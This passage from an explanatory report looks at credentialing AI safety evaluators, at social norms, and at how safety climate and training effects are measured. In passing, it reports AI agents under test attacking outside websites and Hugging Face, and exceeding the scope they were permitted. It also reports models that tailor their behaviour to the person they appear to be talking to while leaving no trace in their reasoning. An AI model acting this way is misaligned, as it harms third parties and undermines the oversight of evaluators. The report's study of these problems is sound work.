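# Training and Credentialing of AI Safety Staff and Its Effect on Organisational Norms

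## What credentials are, what norms are, and how one could produce the other

AI safety staff build safeguards for AI systems, test the systems for dangerous behaviour, or audit the safety practices of the companies that develop them. A credential is any formal recognition that a person has completed training, passed an assessment or met the conditions for practising. Medicine and law have long relied on credentials to keep incompetent people out. People also hope that credentials will change what a workplace treats as normal, including what staff do when a deadline is close and nobody is checking. It is hard to say whether credentials would do this among AI safety staff, partly because few such credentials exist yet.

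Credentialing AI evaluators became a practical question in 2026. AI agents being tested for their hacking ability attacked business and government websites, and legislators and company heads turned to outside evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*. California legislated for outside evaluation, leading AI companies promised to submit to it, and more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for the work. The profession has few settled standards. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development*, found none for what a rigorous audit involves. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, concluded that the field lacks both the criteria and the institutions to certify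 AI evaluators. However, SecureBio, which tests models for biosecurity risks before their release, works to the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. A new nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is working on auditing standards, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

### The staff and their work

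Some AI safety staff are engineers who train models to refuse dangerous requests, build the filters and monitors around them, and set up the closed environments in which tests run. Evaluators, who may work inside or outside the developer, test what a system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Auditors check a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. A company can audit itself, but the new laws and pledges call for outside auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role.

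"Outside" covers more than one arrangement. In *Going pro*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) call an assessment first-party when a company assesses itself, second-party when the assessor has a contract with the company, and third-party when there is no contract between them. They add that the line between second and third party is often unclear in practice.

Nobody has yet settled what AI safety staff must know. Groves and her co-authors interviewed 15 practitioners and experts in AI assurance, the British term for measuring and communicating how far an AI system deserves trust. The interviewees agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each it requires and how to apply them. Kalkar and colleagues would add experimental design, interviewing and knowledge of the setting where the system operates. One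 practitioner in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* described her learning as self-driven and self-paced, because no university course existed. An examining body would have to decide on a syllabus before it could certify anyone.

### Forms of credential

A course certificate records that someone finished a course. An evaluator who attends a three-day workshop on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) may receive a certificate that shows only that they attended.

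A person earns certification by passing an assessment against a published standard. Certification is usually voluntary and time-limited. For example, Certified Information Privacy Professionals must recertify every two years with the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a "Certified Evaluation Professional" modelled on the same association's certificate in AI governance.

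Accreditation is recognition by a higher body that an organisation is fit to train, certify or audit. ABET, an American nonprofit, accredits degree programmes in engineering and computing through expert peer review and periodic reassessment.

Registration is entry on an official list, which the law may require before someone does certain work. Starting in 2029, California will bar unregistered auditors from conducting audits under its AI laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

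A licence is legal permission to practise an occupation. An authority grants it after judging the applicant competent, and can withdraw it. Most countries require dentists to have a licence, but no country requires one for evaluating AI models.

Writers on AI use these words loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes tiered certifications for auditors, applies "accreditation" to the credentials of individuals. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), "professional registration" involves an authority's assessment of a person's skills, so it is close to a licence. The roadmap describes the quality of existing AI assurance certifications as hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* describes how a consortium of British professional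 and standards bodies has since taken up the choice between certification and registration.

### Norms, safety culture and safety climate

An organisational norm is a pattern of conduct that members follow because they believe colleagues follow it and expect it of them. This definition comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). On her account, people prefer to conform to a norm on condition that they believe enough of the relevant group conforms in situations where it applies (an empirical expectation), and that enough of the group expects them to conform and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). How many people count as "enough" varies from person to person.

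A rule differs from a norm because it can sit in a handbook that nobody follows. A skill differs too, since an evaluator may know exactly how to halt a test and never do it. A personal attitude is what someone privately thinks right. The encyclopedia distinguishes this from a normative expectation, which is a belief about other people's beliefs, and reports that often only the expectation affects behaviour. The two can differ widely. In a study by Dawes (1972), every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It could also occur in an office full of cautious evaluators, if each supposed that the others would let a doubtful test run.

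Bicchieri uses a small game to show what a norm adds. Suppose two evaluators share a workload, and stopping a doubtful test causes a delay. Each wants the team to be careful but would like the other to bear the delay. The table ranks the outcomes for one of them. The rankings come from Bicchieri's game, and the evaluators are added as an illustration.

| | Colleague also stops tests | Colleague lets tests run |
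|---|---|---|
| No norm: she stops | Second best | Worst |
| No norm: she lets them run | Best | Third best |
| Norm: she stops | Best | Worst |
| Norm: she lets them run | Third best | Second best |

Without the norm, each evaluator does better by letting tests run, whatever the colleague does, so both let them run and both get their third-best outcome. With the norm, each does better by making the same choice as the colleague, so it is stable for both to stop tests or for both to let them run. Which of these happens depends on what each evaluator expects the other to do. A credential that improves one evaluator's judgement without changing her beliefs about her colleagues may therefore leave the team in the worse outcome, where both let tests run.

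Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013) define norms without requiring this belief about conduct. In their account, a group has a norm when a significant proportion of its members hold the relevant attitudes and a significant proportion know that others hold them. A newly certified team would already have a norm by this definition if everyone approved of stopping a test and knew that the others approved, even if no one had yet stopped one. Bicchieri's definition is stricter and suits a question about daily work better.

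Safety culture and safety climate are broader terms than "norm", and both come from older industries. Safety culture means the shared values, assumptions and practices that determine how an organisation treats hazards. The phrase came into use with an international review of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Safety climate is narrower and more changeable. It means employees' shared perceptions, at a given time, of how much priority safety really has, and researchers usually measure it by survey. A norm is a single pattern of conduct within a culture. A company might have a strong norm about reporting leaked passwords and a weak one about stopping tests, and an overall climate score might not show the difference.

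### Five routes from credential to norm

Teaching is the most familiar way to produce a norm. A course explains why a practice is dangerous, and the trainee comes to believe she should avoid it. Kalkar and colleagues want training for evaluators to develop professional norms and ethics in this way, much as codes of conduct do in healthcare, law and banking. In the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of how this works, people absorb shared values until conforming becomes a need of their own and outside sanctions stop mattering. The evidence for this is mixed. In studies cited in the encyclopedia, normative beliefs about honesty, which usually form in childhood, often failed to match behaviour. Teaching looks more promising when it changes what trainees think other people expect. In an experiment, Schram and Charness (2015) told participants what a group of uninvolved people thought the participants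 should do with a sum of money, and this information affected their choices.

Practising in teams directly shapes the empirical expectation, because colleagues who rehearse a procedure together see each other carry it out. The content of the rehearsal probably matters. Bicchieri and Lev-On (2007) found that letting people talk before a cooperation game helped only when they could discuss relevant topics. By the same reasoning, a drill in halting a test should do more to strengthen the norm of halting tests than a general team-building day.

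A credential can also change a workplace through selection and signalling, without changing any person in it. If careful people are more likely to seek a certificate, and employers hire by certificate, the staff becomes more careful even if the course taught nothing. Researchers call a difference that existed before the credential a selection effect. It makes a course's own effect harder to measure, though an employer may be content with it. The credential is also a signal to colleagues, who can reasonably expect certain conduct from someone who holds it. Kalkar and colleagues propose making an evaluation organisation's official status depend on its staff holding current certification, which would strengthen this route.

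Enforceable duties carry a penalty for breaching them. A certifying body can let a certification lapse and a licensing authority can bar someone from practising, whereas people usually keep a course certificate whatever they do next. The duty may also help an employee who wants to refuse an instruction, since she can point to an obligation that her manager didn't write and can't waive. Sanctions help most when a norm is new, according to the encyclopedia, but someone has to apply them. People who report a colleague lose goodwill and can't be sure that others would do the same. Legal duties also encourage minimal compliance. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the least they can when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. The likely result is decoupling, the separation of an organisation's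 formal safety procedures from its daily work.

Socialisation by colleagues is the remaining route, and it can either spread careful habits or erode them. Newcomers quickly copy the people around them; the encyclopedia's example is how easily people learn new norms when they pass from student to faculty. A team with several credentialed seniors could pass a careful habit on to recruits who have never taken a course. A lone credentialed recruit in a careless team is more likely to lose the habit. Chiodo described outside auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, called that arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both are experienced, but neither gave Krywko a measurement. The concern applies even before the auditors move in,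 because, as Kalkar and colleagues note, the small pool of qualified evaluators already overlaps heavily with company staff and shares their social circles.

### Stop and report: one norm along the whole chain

A credential might be intended to establish the norm that an evaluator who sees a test go outside its permitted scope stops it and reports it. For example, an AI agent with permission to attack a practice server might begin probing a real company's server. The hope is that the evaluator learns what to do and does it, often enough in front of colleagues that the team comes to expect it, and that fewer tests then end in accidents.

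The chain can break at the start, because an evaluator can recognise a breach of scope only if someone has written the scope down and her monitoring tools show her what the agent is doing. The second condition may be getting harder to meet. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that models adapt their behaviour to the person they appear to be talking to. This sometimes showed in the written reasoning of older models, but it no longer does in newer ones. If a breach of scope left as little trace, an evaluator who knew the procedure thoroughly could still let the test continue.

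Suppose that she does notice. Whether she acts depends on transfer of training, which means continuing to use at work what she learned in a course. She may lack the authority to halt a run that a client is paying for, or the time to repeat it. She may also fear losing the next contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the auditor bills, said that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A written exam would reveal little about how evaluators behave under such pressure. Kalkar and colleagues propose adding simulated cases to evaluators' routine work without telling them which cases are tests, as some forensic schemes do. This would reveal more.

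For one evaluator's habit of stopping tests to become a norm, her colleagues have to learn that she does it and come to believe that the team expects the same of them. They may learn nothing if she only reports confidentially to a manager. What they see may also contradict what the course taught. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) ran an experiment in which one participant decided how to split money with another who had no say. Some participants heard what earlier players had done, some heard what earlier players thought people ought to do, and some heard both. Each message influenced choices when the two agreed, but when they conflicted, only the information about what others had done had any effect. The participants were dividing money in a laboratory, while an evaluator has a career at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the result suggests that graduates who return to an office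 where senior staff let doubtful tests run will tend to follow the senior staff rather than the course.

Even when staff follow a norm consistently, accidents may not fall. The agent may do its damage at night, or in seconds, before anyone can react. A manager may receive the report and not fix the faulty test environment. Accidents can also fall for reasons unrelated to norms. If a company began certifying its evaluators in the same month that it installed an automatic block on outside network traffic, it would have trouble telling which change had reduced accidents.

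## How organisational norms are measured

A norm consists partly of what people do and partly of what they believe about one another, so no single instrument captures all of it. A questionnaire can measure whether evaluators think their colleagues would stop a test that has gone out of scope, but not whether anyone has stopped one. A log of halted tests records those decisions but omits whether the evaluator expected thanks or trouble for them. Anyone who wants to know whether a credential changed a norm needs both kinds of evidence and an understanding of how each can mislead.

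### Safety climate surveys

*SEIR model and simulation research on unsafe psychological state propagation* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) credits Dov Zohar with introducing the concept of safety climate. In *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations* (1980), Zohar surveyed factory workers, mostly about their workplace rather than their own carefulness. His questions covered managers' attitudes to safety, the safety officer's status, whether the pace of work left room for caution, and whether being careful helped a worker's promotion or reputation. The question about reputation comes closest to measuring a norm, because it concerns what colleagues reward. Safety inspectors also tended to give higher rankings to factories with better scores.

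*Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)* (Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues, 2011) introduced a questionnaire that is now widely used. Respondents agree or disagree with fifty statements, including that management encourages people to follow safety rules even when the schedule is tight, and that management looks the other way when someone is careless. Other statements begin with "we who work here" and say, for example, that we break safety rules to finish on time, or that we accept dangerous behaviour as long as no accident follows. A version for evaluators would be easy to write, with statements such as "We who work here let a doubtful test finish when a release date is near."

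What a survey item measures depends on whom it describes. "I report every breach of scope" measures what respondents say about themselves, "My colleagues report every breach" measures an empirical expectation, and "My colleagues would think badly of someone who didn't" measures a normative expectation. Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm requires both expectations, so a survey score that averages all three answers could rise after a course even if no norm had changed.

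Surveys are cheap, and they reach people an interviewer would never meet. They are also easy to manipulate, since anyone can see which answers make the company look good. A manager can send the questionnaire just after a safety campaign, or remind staff that a poor score will bring in consultants. Staff in a small team may doubt that their answers are anonymous. A manager whose bonus depends on the score has a reason to coach her team on the questionnaire instead of changing how the team works.

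### When individual answers describe a group

An average can hide disagreement within a team. Suppose two teams of five rate the statement "my colleagues stop a test that leaves its permitted scope" from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Everyone on the first team answers 4, while the second team answers 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2. Both teams average 4.0, but only the first has a common expectation.

Researchers often measure this agreement with an index called r_wg, which compares the spread of a team's answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

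r_wg = 1 − s²/σ², where σ² = (A² − 1)/12

Here s² is the variance of the team's ratings, A is the number of points on the scale, and σ² is the variance we would expect if people picked every point equally often. On a five-point scale σ² is (25 − 1)/12 = 2. The first team's ratings don't vary at all, so s² is 0 and r_wg is 1. In the second team the ratings differ from the average by 1, 1, 1, −1 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 8, and dividing by one less than the number of people gives s² = 2. So r_wg is 1 − 2/2 = 0, meaning the second team agrees no more than people answering at random would.

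Many researchers accept a team's average as a group score when r_wg reaches about 0.7. This cut-off is a convention, and it can be too lenient because people rarely answer at random across the whole scale. A team that answers 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 has a variance of 0.5, so its r_wg is 0.75 and it passes. But if almost nobody in the company ever ticks 1 or 2, whatever the statement, random answering over the remaining three points would have a variance of (9 − 1)/12, or about 0.67. The team's r_wg would then drop to 0.25, because most of the apparent agreement came from a shared habit of ticking high numbers.

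A second statistic, the intraclass correlation or ICC(1), shows how much of the variation in individual answers goes with the team that people belong to. For teams of equal size k,

ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

MSW is the average variance inside teams. MSB is k times the variance of the team averages. Suppose one team answers 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 and another answers 3, 2, 2, 2, 1. The variance inside each is 0.5, so MSW is 0.5. The averages are 4 and 2, which have a variance of 2, so MSB is 5 × 2 = 10. ICC(1) is then 9.5/12, or about 0.79, so a researcher can infer a great deal about someone's answer from their team. Real surveys usually produce much lower values.

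If both teams had answered 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, r_wg would still be 0.75 in each, but MSB would be zero and ICC(1) would be −0.25, which researchers read as no team effect. The staff agree, but not because of anything particular to their team. They may share a company-wide norm or may just all tick 4, and the researcher would have to survey other companies to find out which. ICC(1) also affects how many teams a trial of a credential would need.

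High values on both statistics still don't prove that a norm exists, because members of a team can all hold the same false belief about one another (pluralistic ignorance). If five cautious evaluators all gave the same mistaken answer about their colleagues, their r_wg would be 1. Researchers would detect the mistake only if they also asked each evaluator, in confidence, what she would do herself.

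### Interviews and observation

Some of what sustains a norm is so familiar that people don't mention it. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) uses the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's division of culture into visible artefacts, stated values, and shared assumptions that members take for granted and can't readily put into words. A company's safety policy is a stated value. Its shared assumptions may include that nobody wakes the head of research at 3 a.m. over a strange log entry, and outsiders writing a questionnaire are unlikely to ask about this.

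Interviewers learn more about an organisation's norms by asking about particular events. People are likely to say yes if asked "Do you report problems?" A question such as "What happened the last time a test surprised you?" prompts them to describe who noticed, who decided and what the consequences were for them. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), recommends individual interviews for sensitive subjects and groups of six to twelve for norms that a team shares. ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026) also recommends watching people work, because written procedures and daily practice often differ. In an AI company, an assessor could sit with the evaluators through an overnight run and see what they do when an alarm goes off.

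*Evaluating the Consistency Between Conceptual Frameworks and Factors Influencing the Safe Behavior* (Zahiri Harsini, Bohle and colleagues, 2021) is based on 20 interviews at an Iranian petrochemical company. Its weak point is the choice of interviewees, because the company's safety unit helped to recruit the workers and a member of the safety staff introduced each one to the interviewer. The workers still named poor safety management and supervision among the causes of unsafe behaviour, so the arrangement didn't silence criticism altogether, but it may have softened it to an unknown degree.

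Independent recruitment has its own bias. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recorded interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had published 12 of them when the Czech news site Smartmania reported on the series in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledged that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams were over-represented. Such interviews can show that a view exists inside a company, but not how common it is.

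A company that wanted a good report could choose its most contented staff for interviews or put a manager in the focus group. An assessor who visits every year will also hear increasingly practised answers. Unannounced observation is harder to prepare for, although people tend to behave better when a stranger is watching.

### Paying people to identify the norm

Survey respondents lose nothing by giving whichever answer sounds best. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) instead paid participants for correctly predicting how others would answer. They described a situation and the actions open to someone in it, and asked participants to rate each action from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. A participant earned money if her rating of a randomly selected action matched the most common rating in her session, so her own opinion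 helped her only if others shared it.

Krupka and Weber tested the method on games in which one person divides money with another. In one version, the divider starts with all the money. In another, each person starts with half, and the divider may give some away or take some of the other's. Both versions allow the same final divisions, but participants rated a selfish division as less appropriate when reaching it meant taking. These ratings helped to predict how people behaved in the two versions, which the payoffs alone didn't explain.

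Suppose a researcher asked ten evaluators to rate how appropriate it is to let a doubtful test run until morning, and paid those who matched the most common answer. An evaluator who privately sees no harm in it should still answer "very inappropriate" if she expects most of her colleagues to choose that. But if they all know from the company handbook that the official policy is to stop, they can give that answer and collect the money, even in a team that has never stopped a test. A safety course would make the official answer even easier to guess, so ratings could shift after training even if the office's norms and practices did not.

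Asking about conduct as well reduces this problem. The researcher could pay evaluators for correctly guessing how many of their ten colleagues would let the test run, and check the guesses against the colleagues' confidential answers or, better, against the logs. If the group rates letting it run as very inappropriate but expects seven of the ten to do it, the team has a rule that people recognise but don't follow. Bicchieri and Xiao's result suggests that the expectation would predict a newcomer's behaviour better than the rating would. Small teams could still defeat the method by agreeing on their answers beforehand. The payments are also tiny compared with an evaluator's salary and equity.

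### Reports and stopped tests

Behavioural records capture what staff do, which can differ from what they say. In hazardous industries the most familiar is the near-miss report, an account of an event that could have caused harm but didn't. For AI safety staff, a near-miss report might be a note that an agent tried and failed to reach an outside server.

The number of reports depends on how many hazards there are and what share of them people report. Suppose AI agents exceed their permitted scope 40 times in three months and evaluators report one breach in ten, producing four reports. In the three months after a training course, there are 30 breaches and evaluators report four in ten, producing twelve reports. Reports have tripled even though breaches have fallen by a quarter. If staff become afraid to report, reports can fall even when hazards don't, making the company look safer than it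 is. A company that judges a course by the number of reports could therefore cancel a good course or keep a bad one.

To separate hazards from candour, someone has to count the hazards without relying on staff reports. This is easier in AI testing than on a factory floor because software agents leave records. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to Smartmania, they established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An auditor with similar access could search the logs for breaches of scope and check what fraction of them staff had reported. That fraction measures candour, and it doesn't rise simply because the agents misbehave more. However, it leaves out any breach that the monitoring tools didn't record.

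An assessor can also get a known number of hazards by planting them. If the assessor slips 20 simulated breaches into routine work and evaluators stop 15, the stopping rate is 75%, regardless of what the real agents did that month. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal for hidden test cases would produce this kind of rate. The method works only until evaluators learn to recognise the planted cases, so the assessor has to keep inventing new ones.

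A count of stopped tests also needs careful interpretation, because a team that stopped nothing all year may have had no doubtful tests or may have let them all run. ONR advises nuclear companies to give everyone the authority to stop unsafe work, and advises leaders to celebrate publicly when someone uses it. Celebration should help to spread the norm, because colleagues learn both that people stop work and that the company approves. It also gives staff a reason to stop harmless work to win praise, so the count becomes less informative as the policy succeeds. Bonuses for a month without incidents have the opposite effect, because they reward people for keeping quiet. Trained observers can instead rate a team's conduct against a fixed list, as they do with flight crews, though this takes more labour than counting forms.

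### Climate scores and accidents

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis of personal and workplace influences, found that knowledge about safety and motivation to work safely had the strongest links with safe behaviour. For accidents and injuries, the strongest link was with the climate that a group shared. This is some reason to survey a group's shared perceptions as well as individual knowledge, which is what a written exam mainly tests. But most of the underlying evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the climate or the accidents came first.

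In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, also a meta-analysis, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated studies that measured climate before injuries from studies that measured injuries first. Past injuries predicted an organisation's climate score better than the score predicted later injuries. Workers who have seen a colleague seriously hurt will tend to give management lower marks. The link between climate and later injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Of the survey topics, workers' view of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries.

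These findings make it harder to judge training by comparing scores before and after it. Companies often buy training because something has gone wrong. If an accident lowered the climate score, the score may recover over the following year as memories fade, and the recovery will look like an effect of the course. The comparison would be more convincing if the researcher measured climate and accidents repeatedly for some time before the course, and followed similar teams that didn't take it.

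In *Safety Culture Assessment*, Antonsen (2009) compared a safety culture survey of Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with the official investigation into a gas blowout there in November 2004, which happened during work on a well. The survey, carried out before the accident, had produced favourable results. The investigation found that staff had departed from procedures and understood the risks poorly, and that managers had been too little involved. The two accounts differed so much that Antonsen doubted whether surveys could assess a safety culture before an accident.

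Part of the difference may be hindsight, because investigators who know that a well blew out will look for failings and probably find some. A similar investigation on a platform without a blowout might also have found broken procedures, but in that case the favourable survey had missed them there too. Snorre Alpha is a single case and can't show how often surveys miss such problems, but it does show that a company should keep looking for them even after a good score.

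### The British nuclear inventory and the FAA survey

The Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned researchers at Alliance Manchester Business School to build a survey for British nuclear companies, the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory. It covers senior leadership, line management, accountability, reporting, "challenge" (whether people question what looks wrong) and "immersion" (whether they feel valued and engaged). The full version has 60 items and takes about 20 minutes. There are also 30-item and 15-item versions, but a company has to start with the full one. Once at least ten people have answered, the software can produce a report, and the company can compare its results with benchmarks from 3,480 workers in 15 organisations.

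ONR advises investigating any score that is at least one standard deviation below the industry average. Five of the fifteen benchmarks are below.

| What the items cover | Industry average | Investigate at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of senior leaders | 3.79 | 3.50 |
| Consistency of line managers | 4.42 | 4.26 |
| Feeling safe to report | 4.00 | 3.77 |
| Confidence that reports lead to action | 3.64 | 3.32 |
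| Sensitivity to weak signals of danger | 4.53 | 4.43 |

The gap between feeling safe to report and expecting action can help course designers decide what to teach. ONR suggests that a sense of futility, more than fear, may be the main barrier to reporting in the nuclear industry. Teaching workers how to report, or reassuring them that they wouldn't suffer for it, would not remove that barrier.

The thresholds compare companies with one another, not with any standard of good conduct. A company that scores 4.40 on weak signals falls below the threshold for that measure and should investigate, while one that scores 3.40 on confidence in reporting stays above the threshold there because so much of the industry scores badly. In a young field like AI evaluation, every company might share the same bad habit, and thresholds set this way could make it look normal.

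ONR also warns against applying these benchmarks to single teams. If four people answer 4 to a question about feeling safe to report and the fifth answers 1, the average is 3.4, well under the threshold of 3.77. In a company of a hundred, a single 1 among 4s would give an average of 3.97. Many AI safety teams are small enough for this to matter, and the low answer may be worth hearing. ONR wants companies to use low scores to decide what to ask about in interviews and focus groups, and also to watch how people work.

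The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) annually assesses the culture of its own Office of Aviation Safety, which certifies aircraft and pilots. The National Academies reviewed two rounds of this assessment. In 2022 the office used a general questionnaire on organisational culture, which asked about the behaviour people needed to "fit in". Only 30% of staff answered. Respondents saw the office as more passive and defensive than senior managers wanted it to be, but some couldn't see what the questions had to do with their work. The questionnaire also didn't measure safety culture directly, so the office dropped it.

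For its 2023 survey, FAA specialists wrote more than 80 questions based on ten traits of a safe organisation set out by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each person received 20 of them, chosen at random, to keep the survey short. It took less than eight minutes on average. The response rate rose to 37%, while surveys by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reach 70% or more. FAA officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution, and that leaders needed to explain their decisions better and share more of the lessons they learned.

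The conclusion about speaking up is uncertain because the response rate was only 37%. If, for example, 90% of respondents felt free to speak, the true share in the office could be anywhere from 33% to 96%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond. The mix of managers and frontline staff among the respondents matched the workforce, which rules out one kind of bias. But people who are afraid to speak up may also be afraid to fill in a survey about it, and that bias matters most here. The random selection of questions also meant that, on average, fewer than one employee in ten answered any given question, far too few to work out whether a small team agreed.

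The FAA changed its questionnaire between the first round and the second, and the National Academies committee supported the change. The committee put little weight on the scores and repeated an earlier finding that such surveys are useful mainly because they start conversations between staff and managers. That is a sensible use for an organisation trying to improve, but it is less helpful to an outsider who wants to know whether a credential worked, because the outsider needs the same questions every year.

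### Surveys of AI company staff

Nobody publishes a comparable series for AI companies. The nearest attempt is a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns to protect AI company employees who raise concerns. AIWI invites employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions about what concerns people could raise, what stops them, which channels they have and how the company evaluates what they say. The core survey takes five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension. Coventry University helped develop it, and the university's ethics board approved it. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

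The survey is designed primarily to protect employees. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, so nobody can help or hurt an employer by answering. These choices should encourage honest answers, but the survey probably can't establish a norm in any one company because an unknown share of respondents won't say where they work. Nobody can calculate r_wg for a company or an ICC between companies without knowing respondents' employers.

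AIWI also has to keep out impostors without identifying respondents. It plans to recruit through verified entry points, ask trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and remove contradictory responses. It promises at the top of the survey page to collect no metadata, but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may be compatible, but a nervous employee could well close the page after reading the second.

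*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Of those polled, 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. The question covered accuracy and capability as well as safety, so someone who kept quiet about a flawed sales demonstration counts the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous test result. The 82% also includes anyone who kept quiet even once, such as an employee who spoke up in fifty other meetings. The poll suggests that fear of speaking up is common among people who work on AI, but it doesn't measure the norm in any safety team.

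Records from the companies' own reporting channels would help, but in 2025 the campaign post *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* found that no major AI company published data on how well its channels worked. AIWI points out that companies in other industries do. Even with the data, fewer reports could mean either fewer hazards or less candour. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) says that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers for what the company called mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures, which the three dispute. If internal reports at OpenAI fell over the following months, an outsider couldn't tell whether the tests had become safer or the staff had become more careful about what they wrote down.

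### What outside ratings can see

Several organisations rate AI companies without access to their offices. The best-known rating is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Its summer 2026 edition gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, working mainly from public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine completed.

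Reviewers working this way can see whether a company has a safety framework, whether it has weakened a promise since last year, and whether it publishes its test results. This is useful to a regulator or a customer, and a company can't easily fake a document that it hasn't published. But ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so the index partly measures openness. The four companies that did not answer the survey, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, also ranked in the bottom four. Companies with poor practices may be less inclined to answer, or these four may have lost marks for not answering. It isn't possible to tell which from the grades alone.

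eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. They don't certify how staff behave either. A company could improve its grade by publishing a whistleblowing policy that none of its evaluators would dare to use. Another company might have evaluators who stop doubtful tests every week, write none of it up for the public and do badly in the ratings. If a company announced that all its evaluators had earned a certificate, a reviewer reading public documents could confirm the announcement and the syllabus, but would have no way of knowing what the evaluators did during the next overnight run.

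## What courses and mentoring change

Safety courses are meant to increase trainees' knowledge, so that they work more safely and eventually have fewer accidents. The evidence is weaker for each successive effect. Trainees usually learn something and often behave more safely for a while, but accidents fall much less, if at all. A course meant to establish a norm has to change behaviour, because a norm depends on what people do and what they see colleagues do.

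### From the classroom to the job

*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual account of how training works. In this account, training immediately changes knowledge, attitudes and intentions, which later affect how people work and, in turn, injuries and illness. The course, the trainees and the workplace all influence how much of the effect remains.

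An evaluator's course might start with a lecture on how AI agents leave their permitted scope. She would then practise on logs from a staged breach, halt the run, and hear from the instructor which warning signs she had missed. Transfer of training begins back at work, when she spots a breach in logs that look nothing like those in the exercise and halts that run too. The transfer lasts only if she still does this months later without reminders. An exam on the last day of the course is too early to measure whether transfer happens or lasts.

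Safety training seems to work better when it includes practice. *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) combined 95 studies with 20,991 participants and grouped training methods by how actively trainees took part. Lectures, pamphlets and videos were the least active, followed by programmed instruction and feedback. The most active were hands-on training and behavioural modelling, in which trainees watch someone do a task well and then try it themselves. Workers learned more from the more active methods, which were also associated with fewer accidents, illnesses and injuries, though behaviour improved with every method. A later meta-analysis, *The Dread Factor* (Burke, 2011), found that active methods had a clear advantage where the hazard was severe and a smaller one where it was mild. If that holds for AI, evaluators who test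 whether models can help to make weapons need hands-on practice more than lectures.

The studies in the 2006 analysis were quasi-experimental, meaning researchers compared groups without assigning people to them at random. A company that pays for hands-on training may also have better equipment and more attentive managers, and these could explain some of the fall in accidents.

### Knowledge, behaviour and injuries

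Robson and colleagues accepted only randomised trials. They found 22, published between 1996 and 2007, of which eight were sound enough to use for comparing training with no training. They measured effects with the standardised mean difference, d, which divides the gap between trained and untrained workers by the spread of individual scores:

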